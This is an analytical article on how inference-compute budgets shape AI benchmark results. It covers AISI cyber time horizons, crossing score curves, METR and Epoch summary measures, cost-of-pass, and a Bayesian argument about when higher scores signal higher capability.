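AISI had begun to question its token limits before this paper. In March 2026, its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests run with Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Until late 2025, extra budget had rarely changed such results, because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. The newer models kept making progress at 10 to 50 times the usual budget.

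About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In a suite of 71 tasks, that would be about six. Each doubling of the budget raised the score on the whole suite by roughly the same number of points. Runs at the 50-million limit cost around $10 on average, and none cost more than $60. AISI warned that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely and couldn't fully separate the models' contribution from that of the software around them.

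In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues examined the individual tasks behind this steady rise in the average. They found that successful runs on any one task tend to use similar numbers of tokens. A model's chance of solving the task therefore stays near zero until the budget approaches that number, and then climbs quickly. If a task takes about 20 million tokens, a tester who stops at 5 million will see almost only failures. With independent short attempts, the number of tokens needed for a first success varies much more, because each attempt has the same chance of succeeding. The researchers also found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve.

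### Time horizons

A time horizon expresses a model's success rates as a task length. Evaluators estimate how long each task would take a human expert, fit a curve to the model's success rate at each length, and find the task length at which the curve drops to a chosen level (80% for AISI). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, estimates that with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

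The horizon depends heavily on the budget. In AISI's July results, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the best models of the time, the estimated horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

Progress also appeared faster at the larger budget, where the trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million.

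The evidence that horizons grow with the budget is good, but there is much less evidence for the 14-hour figure. In May, the longest task in the suite took 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. Unless AISI added longer tasks before July, 14 hours is an extrapolation. AISI also said in May that without the 2.5-million limit, success rates were too high to calculate horizons. The July estimates use a penalised fit, which can give a finite estimate even when a model almost never fails, but that estimate depends partly on the size of the penalty.

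The 2-hour figure is hard to interpret too. With 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 already solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and Mythos Preview solved all six. The steeper trend is based on the same horizon estimates, so "60%" is a rough figure.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a similar effect in a separate study. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had time horizons of about three hours at a 50% success rate with 2 million tokens. According to a summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, rerunning GPT-5.3 Codex's failures with 10 million tokens raised its horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Part of that increase is probably luck, because the model got a second try at only the tasks it had failed.

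### Human time and tokens

The horizon grows with the budget partly because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI took 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures time horizons. For each task, it found the smallest number of tokens with which any agent had succeeded. This number rose with human working time t roughly as

tokens ∝ t^a, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0.

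A task that takes a person twice as long needs about 62% more tokens if a = 0.7 and twice as many if a = 1. Individual tasks varied a lot around the trend. No model completed The Last Ones, a task that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

The post also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These don't fit the formula. A 40-hour week is 2,400 minutes, so if a one-minute task uses 5,000 tokens, even a = 1 gives only 12 million for the week.

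Using the cheapest successful run may also exaggerate the link, because agents solve easy tasks many times, and the cheapest of many successful runs tends to be cheaper than the cheapest of a few.

On problems that combine mathematics and programming, a higher token limit may not extend the horizon nearly as much as it did on AISI's cyber tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses an online collection of such problems. Tokens per correct answer rose less than proportionally with the time that strong human solvers took, while the chance of success fell exponentially. With an exponential fall, a model that solves half of the three-hour problems would solve only a quarter of the six-hour ones. The models fell to 50% success on problems that took people only a few hours. The paper concludes that reliability held the models back more than the effort each success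 required.

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, points out in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that models' costs may rise because they use more compute on the same task or because they now complete larger tasks. Larger tasks also cost more when people do them, since a week's work costs more than an hour's. Redwood thinks most recent progress probably doesn't come from unsustainable increases in spending.

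### Evidence from newer models

The newest model in the main experiment dates from March 2026. Later studies cover newer models, but their tasks are less varied or they control the budget less closely.

*When Agents Slow Down* (September 2026) covers the widest range of budgets, testing four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It compares the quality of solutions using Elo ratings, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points means winning ten times as often as losing. Independent attempts provide a baseline. If one side keeps the best of ten attempts and the other keeps the best of a hundred, the second side is ten times as likely to have the best solution overall, so each tenfold increase in attempts is worth exactly 400 points. The agents kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but in the later part of the range each tenfold increase in tokens brought a smaller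 gain than the one before, and working adaptively no longer improved results faster than starting afresh each time.

*OpenRUA* (October 2026) found diminishing returns from larger budgets when models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5 controlled robots, though the gains varied considerably between models. Its score curves are based on the first moment of success in each run, so they can't fall as the budget grows.

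A model's scores can stay flat as the budget rises even if the model hasn't reached its limit. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose with spending, but DeepSeek v4 Pro barely improved. The researchers explain that they had stopped its runs at a low spending cap, so there was hardly any high-budget work to measure.

Two studies of agents found no link between tokens and success. *SREGym* (2026) tested agents that diagnose and repair faults in online services. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used the most tokens but did worse than Anthropic's Claude Code. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that higher token use in programming didn't go with higher accuracy. But these studies compared different agents or different tasks, so we can't tell from them how one agent would do on the same task with a higher token limit.

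There is also strong evidence that reach has continued to grow. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs also cost substantially less at the same price per token. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* reported that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into a better-defended simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. These improvements between models are large, but they don't show whether newer models also gain more from each extra token.

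In some of the newest results, raising the reasoning effort lowered the total cost, which also complicates the idea of a budget as a single quantity. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports tests of the model at several levels of reasoning effort on a set of unfamiliar games. At low effort it scored 17.5% and cost $38,166. At maximum effort it scored 62.7% and cost $26,098. *OpenRUA* reports the same pattern with robots. Higher effort made GPT-6 Astra write more at each turn, but the average cost of a run fell from $11.80 to $10.00. A tester who chooses low effort to save compute may therefore spend more and get a worse score.

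On ARC-AGI-3, the surrounding software affected the score even more than the effort setting did. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra with an OpenAI adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the next, according to R&D World. At low effort, the model scored 98.0% with the adapter, 80 points more than without it. The run with the adapter cost $21,298, a little over half as much as the run without it.

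## Comparing systems tested at different budgets

Suppose one evaluator tests model A with 10 million tokens per task and reports a score of 60. Another tests model B on the same benchmark with 1 million tokens and reports 52. A buyer who sees only these two scores will choose A. Whether that is the right choice depends on the rest of both capability curves. Let c be the inference compute per task in units of 100,000 tokens, and let the curves be

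A: 50 + 5 × log₁₀(c)

B: 40 + 12 × log₁₀(c)

| Tokens per task | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50 | 40 |
| 1 million | 55 | 52 |
| 10 million | 60 | 64 |
| 100 million | 65 | 76 |

A starts higher, but B gains more from each tenfold increase.

### Crossing curves and dominance

The two scores are equal when 7 × log₁₀(c) = 10, which gives c ≈ 26.8, or about 2.7 million tokens. A leads below that budget, for example by 55 to 52 with 1 million tokens each. B leads above it, by 64 to 60 with 10 million tokens each, so A led in the published scores only because its evaluator allowed more tokens.

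Which of these two systems is more capable therefore depends on the budget. One would be more capable at every budget only if its curve dominated the other's, meaning it lay above it everywhere. Dominance over a limited range is often enough in practice. Someone who will always use more than 2.7 million tokens per task can treat B as the better model and ignore the scores at smaller budgets. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets over a large shared range, which would reveal a crossing inside that range.

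Scores from unmatched budgets can sometimes show which system would score higher at the same budget. Suppose B had scored 62 with 1 million tokens, against A's 60 with 10 million. If neither system's score falls as its budget grows, then at every budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens, B scores at least 62 and A at most 60. This inference works when the system with the smaller budget scores higher. When the system with the larger budget scores higher, as A actually did, either system could score higher at equal budgets. The argument also requires the rest of the protocol to be the same, and it fails on tasks where longer reasoning lowers accuracy.

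Real curves do cross, at least at small budgets. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) tested four open models with budgets of 64 to 4,096 output tokens per question. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Llama-3.3 70B beat GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4% to 48.6% at 256 tokens, but at 1,024 tokens GPT-OSS had the highest score of the four models, 92.3%. On 500 competition problems, Llama led GPT-OSS by 15 points at 1,024 tokens. GPT-OSS led by 3.7 points at 4,096 tokens, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

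These limits are so tight that many answers never finished, and an unfinished answer counted as wrong. The researchers repeated the comparison on questions that all four models had finished. GPT-OSS kept its lead on two benchmarks, but both of those checks were at 4,096 tokens, so they don't show that the order reverses among finished answers. On the competition problems, Qwen-3 32B took the lead instead. The crossings apply to a user who has to impose a hard limit on length, but they are much weaker evidence about models that have room to finish.

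Which of two settings of one model scores higher can also depend on the token limit. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) compared models with reasoning on and off under a limit of 512 tokens, which covered both the written reasoning and the answer. Turning reasoning on lowered the score by 36 points for a model with 8 billion parameters and by 77 points for one with 27 billion. For the larger model, reasoning mode matched the score without reasoning only when the limit was high enough for about 97% of its chains of reasoning to finish.

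### Reducing a curve to one number

A leaderboard shows one number per model, and there are several ways to reduce a curve of score against budget to one number. A July 2026 note from METR lists them, with s(x) as the score an agent reaches after using x amount of money, tokens or time.

Some of the measures need a price and a human comparison, so for the example we assume that both models' tokens cost $10 per million ($1 buys 100,000 tokens) and that a human expert with a budget of x dollars would score 10 + 25 × log₁₀(x). The table also includes cost-of-pass, which comes from a different group of researchers.

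| Measure | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at $10 | s(10) | 55 | 52 |
| Score at $100 | s(100) | 60 | 64 |
| Score at plateau | s(x) once the slope is small | none | none |
| Spending to score 55 | s⁻¹(55) | $10 | $18 |
| Spending to score 60 | s⁻¹(60) | $100 | $46 |
| Score net of cost, a point being worth $2 | highest value of s(x) − x/2 | 51.0 | 47.0 |
| Score net of cost, a point being worth $10 | highest value of s(x) − x/10 | 54.5 | 55.4 |
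| Spending horizon | largest x at which s(x) ≥ the human score | $100 | $203 |
| Cost-of-pass, $1 per attempt | cost ÷ chance of success | $2.00 | $2.50 |
| Cost-of-pass, $100 per attempt | cost ÷ chance of success | $167 | $156 |

**Score at a fixed budget** is what most benchmark results report. It is a good summary only if both curves have flattened by that budget. AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens for cyber time horizons so that results stay comparable over the years, and accepts that this understates what the models can do. At that limit, A would score 57.0 and B 56.8, so the models would look nearly equal to an evaluator, although B scores 4 points higher at 10 million tokens and 11 points higher at 100 million.

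**Score at plateau** gives each model enough compute for its score to level off, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose a budget. METR has used this approach in its work on time horizons. It fails here because neither curve levels off. Each tenfold increase in compute keeps adding 5 points for A and 12 for B. An evaluator could instead stop where the curve's slope falls below some fixed number of points per million tokens. With a threshold of five points, A scores 53.2 and B scores 52.2. With a threshold of one point, A scores 56.7 and B scores 60.6. The winner depends on the threshold, which is no better than having it depend on the budget.

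**Spending at fixed score** is useful for tracking how fast a given level of performance gets cheaper. A is cheaper for any target below 57.1, and B is cheaper for any target above it. If one model needed half as much compute as another for every score, the ratio of their costs would be the same at every target and would fully describe the difference between them. METR doubts that new models usually differ from old ones in this way, because new models also reach scores that older ones could hardly have reached at any price. The measure has no finite value for a target that a model never reaches.

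The note also considers the slope, which is 5 points per tenfold increase in tokens for A and 12 for B. The slope measures how much a model's score rises with a larger budget, but not the score it starts from. At 100,000 tokens, B is 10 points behind A despite its steeper slope.

**Score net of cost** lets each model run at the budget that suits it best. METR defines it with a utility function U(s, x), which says how good it is to get score s after spending x. The adjusted score ŝ is the score that, if it were free, would be just as good as the model at its best budget:

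U(ŝ, 0) = max over x of U(s(x), x)

The simplest method is for the buyer to convert cost into points and subtract it from the score. If a point is worth $10 per task, A does best at about 2.2 million tokens and B at 5.2 million, and B scores slightly higher. B wins whenever a point is worth more than about $7.50, so buyers who value a point differently can rank the models differently. One buyer may also not value all points equally. METR points out that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. To use this method for a hazard gate, the evaluator would need to know what a point is worth to an attacker.

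**The spending horizon**, which METR calls the expenditure horizon, is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a person with the same budget. It uses the whole curve and gives a figure that managers can understand. However, when the agent's curve and the human curve have similar slopes, a small change in either slope can move the horizon a lot. If the expert in the example gained 20 points per tenfold increase in budget instead of 25, A's horizon would rise from $100 to $464 and B's from $203 to about $5,600. If an agent does better than people at every budget, the curves never cross and there is no horizon, but evaluators can still compare costs at a given score. To reach 60, the expert and A each need $100 and B needs $46, so the expert costs about 2.2 times as much as B.

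METR (2026) applied the spending horizon to a real problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to cut the time needed to train a small language model. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. METR then started agents from a record of 85.56 seconds and estimated their horizons at between $0 and $3,000. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR re-tested their final programs. Each curve had tracked the best result so far, and training times vary enough that some runs look fast by luck.

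The estimated human cost is very uncertain, and METR tested none of the models released since Opus 4.8. The Decoder also notes that horizons of this size are tiny compared with the estimated $250,000 of human effort already put into the contest. An agent that beats people at $1,000 can't just repeat that result 250 times. According to METR, this is because an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, and more spending brings little once it has found them.

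All of these measures also depend on how the evaluator produced the curve. Reading scores at several budgets from one long run takes less compute than making a separate run at each budget. But METR warns that the two methods agree only if the agent would have behaved the same way under the smaller budget. An agent told it has 10 million tokens may spend the first million exploring, while one told it has only a million may try to answer immediately.

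### Cost-of-pass

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, start from a single problem instead of a curve. If each attempt costs C and succeeds with probability R, independently of the others, the first success takes 1/R attempts on average. The expected cost of a correct answer is therefore

v = C / R

When a model can't solve the problem at all, R is zero and the cost is infinite. The formula also assumes that someone can recognise the correct answer at no extra cost.

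The cost-of-pass formula is easy to misuse on a benchmark average. The table above gives A a cost-of-pass of $2 at $1 per attempt, assuming that A has a 50% chance on every task. If A instead always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, its cost-of-pass is $1 on the tasks it solves and infinite on the others, so $2 is wrong for every task. Cost-of-pass also tends to favour small budgets. Raising A's budget from $1 to $100 per attempt increases its cost per success from $2 to $167, because its score rises by only 10 percentage points. For a task that A can solve only with a long run, however, cost-of-pass is finite only at the $100 budget.

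Erol and colleagues keep the average cost finite by assuming a human expert is also available and counting, for each problem, the cost of the model or the expert, whichever is lower. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and the best choice depended on the task. For adding two-digit numbers, Llama-3.1-8B cost about $0.00005 per problem and OpenAI's o1 cost $0.019, about 400 times as much. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the average cost per problem was $15.33 with Llama and the expert available, but $2.85 with o1 and the expert. Voting among several answers and asking a model to revise its work rarely saved money, because the gain in accuracy was too small to offset the cost of the extra tokens.

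### Tokens, dollars and time

So far A's and B's tokens have both cost $10 per million. Suppose B's cost $20. With 5 million tokens each, B still scores higher, 60.4 to 58.5. But with a budget of $50 each, A still gets 5 million tokens while B gets only 2.5 million, and B scores lower, 56.8 to 58.5. The price change alone moves the point where the two models' score curves cross from about $27 to about $88.

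Rankings often change when budgets are measured in dollars instead of tokens. In *DataSpace* (2026), a test of data-analysis agents, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.6% and Grok 4.5 scored 66.3%. GPT used 74% fewer tokens and 39% less time per task, but cost $0.20 per task compared with Grok's $0.17. A buyer comparing token use might therefore prefer GPT, even though Grok was cheaper and scored slightly higher. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) looked for models that no other model beat on accuracy and spending together. Claude Opus 4.1 qualified on three of eight benchmarks when spending was measured in tokens, but on only one when it was measured in dollars.

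Ranking models by response time can give yet another order. On *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer-management software, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest accuracy, 83.6%, and used the fewest tokens. But Nemotron 3.5 Lightning responded fastest, with an accuracy of 64.3%. Price was a poor guide to quality, since the runs with known prices cost between $2.14 and $191, and the most expensive came second on accuracy.

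Token counts don't change when a company changes its prices, but a token doesn't represent the same amount of computation in every model, because a larger model does more arithmetic for each one. *OckBench* (2025) reports that Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,200 tokens and scored 21.5%, while the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B averaged 26,200 tokens and scored 67.5%. As its name indicates, the larger model uses about 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token. If arithmetic per token is proportional to the parameters in use, the small model used 4.4 times as many tokens but only about 2.3 times as much computation.

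Tokens within a single run also differ in price. Providers charge much less for text they have recently processed and stored, such as the history an agent keeps rereading. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of programming runs at the list prices of one model, Kimi K3. At low effort, stored input made up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the cost, while output made up under 4% of the tokens and 54% of the cost. Budgets in total tokens, such as those of McFadyen and colleagues, therefore consist mostly of the cheapest tokens.

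Measuring budgets in dollars combines all these differences into the amount a buyer pays, and can include costs besides tokens. In most of METR's NanoGPT runs, 70% to 90% of the cost came from the agents' experiments on rented hardware. But a curve in dollars goes out of date when prices change, and one model can have several prices at once. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) lists the model at half price for work that can wait, and at 2.5 times the price for a fast mode that generates text 1.5 times as quickly.

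Comparing systems at equal running time favours those that make parallel attempts. Noam Brown (2026), in *RL for LLMs*, a Stanford lecture, notes that parallel methods give an answer sooner but use compute less efficiently than one long chain of reasoning. An evaluator who gives each system the same amount of time may therefore prefer a system that scores lower than its rival when both use the same number of tokens.

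An effort setting such as "high" is not a unit of compute. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) tested one model on 30 AIME problems, five times each, with high effort and with the setting left out. High effort cost about one cent more per call, with no detectable difference in accuracy. Using the same setting on two different models is an even weaker sign that they used the same amount of compute.

Dollars and waiting time are usually the right units for a quality gate, because the buyer has limits on both. Dollars are also a sensible unit for a hazard gate, because an attacker has limited money. Tokens are more useful for tracking one family of models over several years, as long as the models are of similar size.

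### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4

Noam Brown of OpenAI argues in his talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that single-number benchmarks obscure trends in capability and safety. In his Stanford lecture, he uses GPT-5.5 as an example and says the right way to evaluate a model is to plot its score against compute or time. OpenAI's April 2026 announcement of GPT-5.5 gave one number per test.

| Test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
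|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line jobs) | 75.1% | 82.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 57.7% | 58.6% |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | 27.1% | 35.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 52.1% | 52.2% |
| CyberGym (cybersecurity) | 79.0% | 81.8% |

Both models ran at the "xhigh" effort setting, and the scores come without token counts. From these scores alone, GPT-5.5 looks much better at some tasks and about the same at others. But OpenAI adds that on three programming tests, including Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.5 scored higher while using fewer tokens. If extra tokens wouldn't have lowered either model's score, GPT-5.5 leads on those tests at both models' token counts and at every count between them.

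The comparison is less clear-cut in dollars, because GPT-5.5's tokens cost twice as much as GPT-5.4's. According to AI News, GPT-5.5 uses fewer tokens in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, so it costs only about 20% more per task. (That implies about 40% fewer tokens.) Since GPT-5.5 still costs more, its higher scores don't settle which model is better for the same money.

A rough calculation suggests that GPT-5.5 would still score higher if both models had the same budget. On a log scale, spending 20% more is only 0.08 of a tenfold increase. To close the gap with that extra money, GPT-5.4 would have to gain 96 points per tenfold increase on Terminal-Bench, where it trails by 7.6 points, and about 11 on SWE-Bench Pro. McFadyen and colleagues measured average gains of 9.2 and 1.0, respectively, just above the usual budgets. The calculation assumes that the 20% figure for Codex also holds for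 the benchmarks, but that figure would have to be badly wrong to change the result on Terminal-Bench.

The size of the improvement on cybersecurity depends heavily on the test. GPT-5.5 leads by 2.8 points on CyberGym. On AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, it led by 19 points, 71.4% to 52.4%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tasks differ in difficulty, and the budgets may have differed too, so we can't tell from the two gaps how much of the improvement depends on long runs. To find out, an evaluator would have to run both models on the same tasks at several budgets.

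### Spending more per task, or doing larger tasks

A new model may cost more per task than its predecessor because it completes longer tasks. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research accounts for this by dividing the model's cost by what a person would cost for the same task. Suppose a person charges $100 an hour. An old model completes one-hour tasks for $5, and a new one completes eight-hour tasks for $40. Spending per task has risen eightfold, but both models cost 5% as much as the person. If the new model needed $400 for its eight-hour tasks, it would cost 50% as much as the person.

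Greenblatt uses "inference scaling" only for the second case. That kind of progress soon runs out, because the model is no cheaper than the person once its cost approaches 100% of theirs. The first kind can be repeated with each new model.

Greenblatt expects any one model to show both patterns. On short tasks, its cost rises in proportion to task length, as a person's would. Past some length, each extension takes disproportionately more compute. He suggests that for work that is easy to check, doubling the length of task a model can do might take eight times the compute. A more capable model stays in the proportional range for longer. Greenblatt illustrated the distinction with curves drawn from invented data, so they aren't evidence that recent models follow this pattern. He also allows for exceptions, such as the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical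 Olympiad, which probably did rely on spending much more relative to human cost.

AISI's estimates of how token use grows with human working time fit the proportional part of the pattern fairly well. Under the lowest estimate, the model's cost as a share of the person's falls by about a fifth each time the task doubles in length. One reader of Greenblatt's post proposed testing this directly by checking whether spending per task is doubling faster than the length of tasks that models can complete.

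The distinction also affects what counts as a matched budget. A limit of $20 per task is 20% of the human cost of a one-hour task and 0.5% of the human cost of a 40-hour one. Two models tested under that limit have equal budgets, but the comparison on long tasks will favour whichever works better on a small budget. An evaluator who wants to know which model could replace more human work should set the limit as a share of human cost.

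### What Epoch's index does with the budget

The Epoch Capabilities Index extends the simple formula of item response theory. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model on a benchmark as

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The estimates cover 264 models and 59 benchmarks. None of the three quantities represents inference compute.

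The budget affects the index at an earlier step, because Epoch uses only each model's highest score on a benchmark. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* says the aim is to capture the upper end of what the model can do. So the index is closest to METR's score at plateau, but only if somebody tested the model at a large enough budget. A model's best scores may also come from different settings on different benchmarks.

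The difference in budgets between models A and B would cause an error of about 6 index points on a benchmark with α = 0.08, the value Epoch gives for one called WeirdML. Solving the formula for C puts A, which scored 60% with 10 million tokens, 4.1 points above B, which scored 52% with 1 million. If both had 10 million tokens, B would be 2.1 points ahead. An error of 6 points would be large, because a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. On a benchmark with α = 0.21, like ARC-AGI, the error would be about 2.4 points. The real index needs at least four benchmarks per model, so a single unmatched result would distort it less than this, but the error could remain large if the same model had the smaller budget on most of them.

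Taking the highest score also slightly favors models tested at many settings, since they have had more chances of a lucky result.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which used an earlier version of the method, includes test settings in its list of estimates, with entries such as o3 at high effort and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 64,000 thinking tokens. If the index had a separate entry for each model at each budget, readers could see how each model's capability changes with budget and whether the ranking of two models changes too. This would require many more test results, because each entry would have to meet the four-benchmark minimum by itself.

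## When a higher score is evidence of higher capability

McFadyen and colleagues found that scores are often published without the inference compute budget used to produce them. Anyone who sees only the score has to treat the budget as unknown and ask whether a higher-scoring system is still likely to be more capable.

A simple model of the problem is

S = θ + b

where S is the reported score, θ is what the system would score at a small standard budget, and b is the number of points that extra compute added. If every tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, a system tested at 1 million tokens instead of 100,000 has b = 15. The reader knows S, but not θ or b.

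The model resembles classical test theory, which splits a person's test score into a true score and a random error unrelated to ability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that nearly all AI benchmarks rely on this theory without stating it, and that AI systems break its assumptions. Prompts, settings and inference-time strategies shift a system's scores systematically, so Jo and Wilson add a separate term for each influence. The points gained from compute, b, are one more such term. They would appear again in a second test at the same budget, so they aren't luck. But a reader who doesn't know the budget has to treat b as an error, with a distribution that reflects how budgets vary between systems.

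### When a higher score is always better news

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) shows when a higher reading is better news about a hidden quantity. Milgrom calls one reading more favourable than another if it leads to more optimistic beliefs, whatever someone believed beforehand, unless they were already certain. "More optimistic" means that, for every level of capability, the chance that θ exceeds it is at least as high after the more favourable reading as after the other, and for some levels it is higher. Expected θ is then higher too.

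The argument starts from Bayes' theorem. Take two possible capabilities, a high one H and a low one L. After the reader sees the score,

new odds of H against L = old odds × (chance of this score given H) / (chance of this score given L)

The old odds are what the reader believed before seeing the score, so only the fraction, known as the likelihood ratio, depends on the score. If this ratio rises with the score for every pair of capability levels with H above L, a condition called the monotone likelihood ratio property, then a higher score is always evidence of higher capability. Milgrom proved that the condition is also necessary, so if the ratio falls anywhere, there are some prior beliefs for which the higher of two scores indicates lower capability.

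Milgrom also gives an example in which the condition fails. Profit is the sum of an employee's effort, which is between 0 and 0.9, and luck, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A profit of 0.1 can come only from an effort of 0.1 without luck, and a profit of 1.0 only from zero effort with luck, so the employer can sensibly pay less for the higher profit.

### Log-concave gains and Efron's theorem

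In the additive model, a system with capability θ scores S only if b equals S − θ. Whether the likelihood ratio rises therefore depends entirely on the distribution of b. It rises, or at least never falls, if the density of b is log-concave, which means that a graph of its logarithm never bends upwards. Oudghiri (2020), in *Generalizations of Efron's theorem*, gives the formal definition. A density g is log-concave if, for all x and y and every t from 0 to 1,

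g(tx + (1 − t)y) ≥ g(x)^t × g(y)^(1 − t)

According to *Log-Concavity and Strong Log-Concavity* (Saumard and Wellner, 2014), the normal, logistic and uniform distributions are all log-concave. A log-concave density has no gaps or separate peaks, and its tails are no heavier than those of an exponential distribution.

This shape works because the curve log g never bends upwards. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is log g(S − H) − log g(S − L). Since S − L is always larger than S − H, the slope of log g at S − L is never greater than its slope at S − H. The difference between the two terms, and therefore the ratio, grows or stays the same as S rises. Saumard and Wellner's review also shows the converse, that no other shape gives a monotone ratio for every pair of capabilities.

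Bradley Efron proved a related theorem in 1965. If θ and b are independent and both have log-concave densities, then the expected value of anything that increases with θ and b never falls as S rises. This applies to both expected θ and expected b, so a higher score is evidence of a larger budget as well as a better model. Saumard and Wellner (2017) note in *Efron's monotonicity property for measures on ℝ²* that the result for expected θ holds whatever the distribution of θ, as long as b is independent of θ and has a log-concave density. This is useful because model capabilities may well cluster by generation, which could make the density of θ not log-concave.

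If θ and b are normally distributed, an extra point of score raises the expected value of each by its share of the total variance. For example, if θ has a standard deviation of 5 points and b has one of 6, their variances are 25 and 36, so an extra point raises expected θ by 25/61, or 0.41 points, and expected b by 0.59.

For whole-number gains, Oudghiri gives the condition as p(k)² ≥ p(k − 1) × p(k + 1), where p(k) is the probability of gaining k points. The possible gains must also have no gaps between them. The inequality only compares neighbouring values, so without this second requirement a budget worth either 0 or 20 points would pass, even though a higher score may not be evidence of higher capability when budgets are that far apart.

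### Two budgets and a reversal

Suppose θ is normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. Nine out of ten systems run at the standard budget, so b = 0. The tenth runs at a much larger budget worth 20 points. Budgets are unrelated to capability. (These numbers are invented for illustration, as are those in the variations below.)

A system that scores 60 has either θ = 60 and the standard budget or θ = 40 and the large budget. Both capabilities are 10 points from the mean and equally common, so the odds remain nine to one in favor of the standard budget. Expected θ is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58.

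A system that scores 66 has a capability of either θ = 66 or, if it had the large budget, θ = 46. A capability of 66 is 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, while 46 is 0.8 below the mean and about 120 times as common. That outweighs the nine-to-one odds against the large budget, so the system probably had the large budget.

| Score | Chance of the large budget | Expected θ |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.2% | 55.0 |
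| 60 | 10% | 58.0 |
| 63 | 55% | 52.0 |
| 66 | 93% | 47.4 |
| 70 | 99.7% | 50.1 |
| 75 | over 99.9% | 55.0 |

Expected θ peaks at 58.1 when the score is about 59.5, falls to 47.4 at about 66, and then rises again. A system that scores 66 therefore has a lower expected θ than a system with no score, for which expected θ is 50.

We normally expect an estimate to fall between the prior average and the new reading. *Updating Toward the Signal*, by Chambers and Healy, shows that it does if the hidden quantity and the error both have symmetric distributions with a single peak. That result doesn't apply here, because b has two possible values with unequal probabilities. A score of 66 gives an estimate of 47.4, which is below the prior average of 50.

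The overall correlation between score and capability in this example is still 0.64, so someone who checked only whether higher scores generally go with higher capability would find nothing wrong.

### How large the gap has to be

Let Δ be the number of points the larger budget adds, σ the standard deviation of θ, and p the chance, given the score, that the system had the larger budget. With two budgets and normally distributed capability, expected θ changes with each extra point of score at a rate of

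1 − (Δ/σ)² × p × (1 − p)

The product p × (1 − p) is at most 1/4, so the rate becomes negative somewhere only if Δ is more than twice σ. In the example, Δ is four times σ. How rare the larger budget is affects where the reversal occurs, but not whether it does.

Gains of 20 points are at the high end of what testers have measured, and the average gains on Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath were closer to 12. If Δ is 12 and σ is still 5, expected θ falls by only 1.4 points as the score rises by about 5 points, a drop too small to change many decisions.

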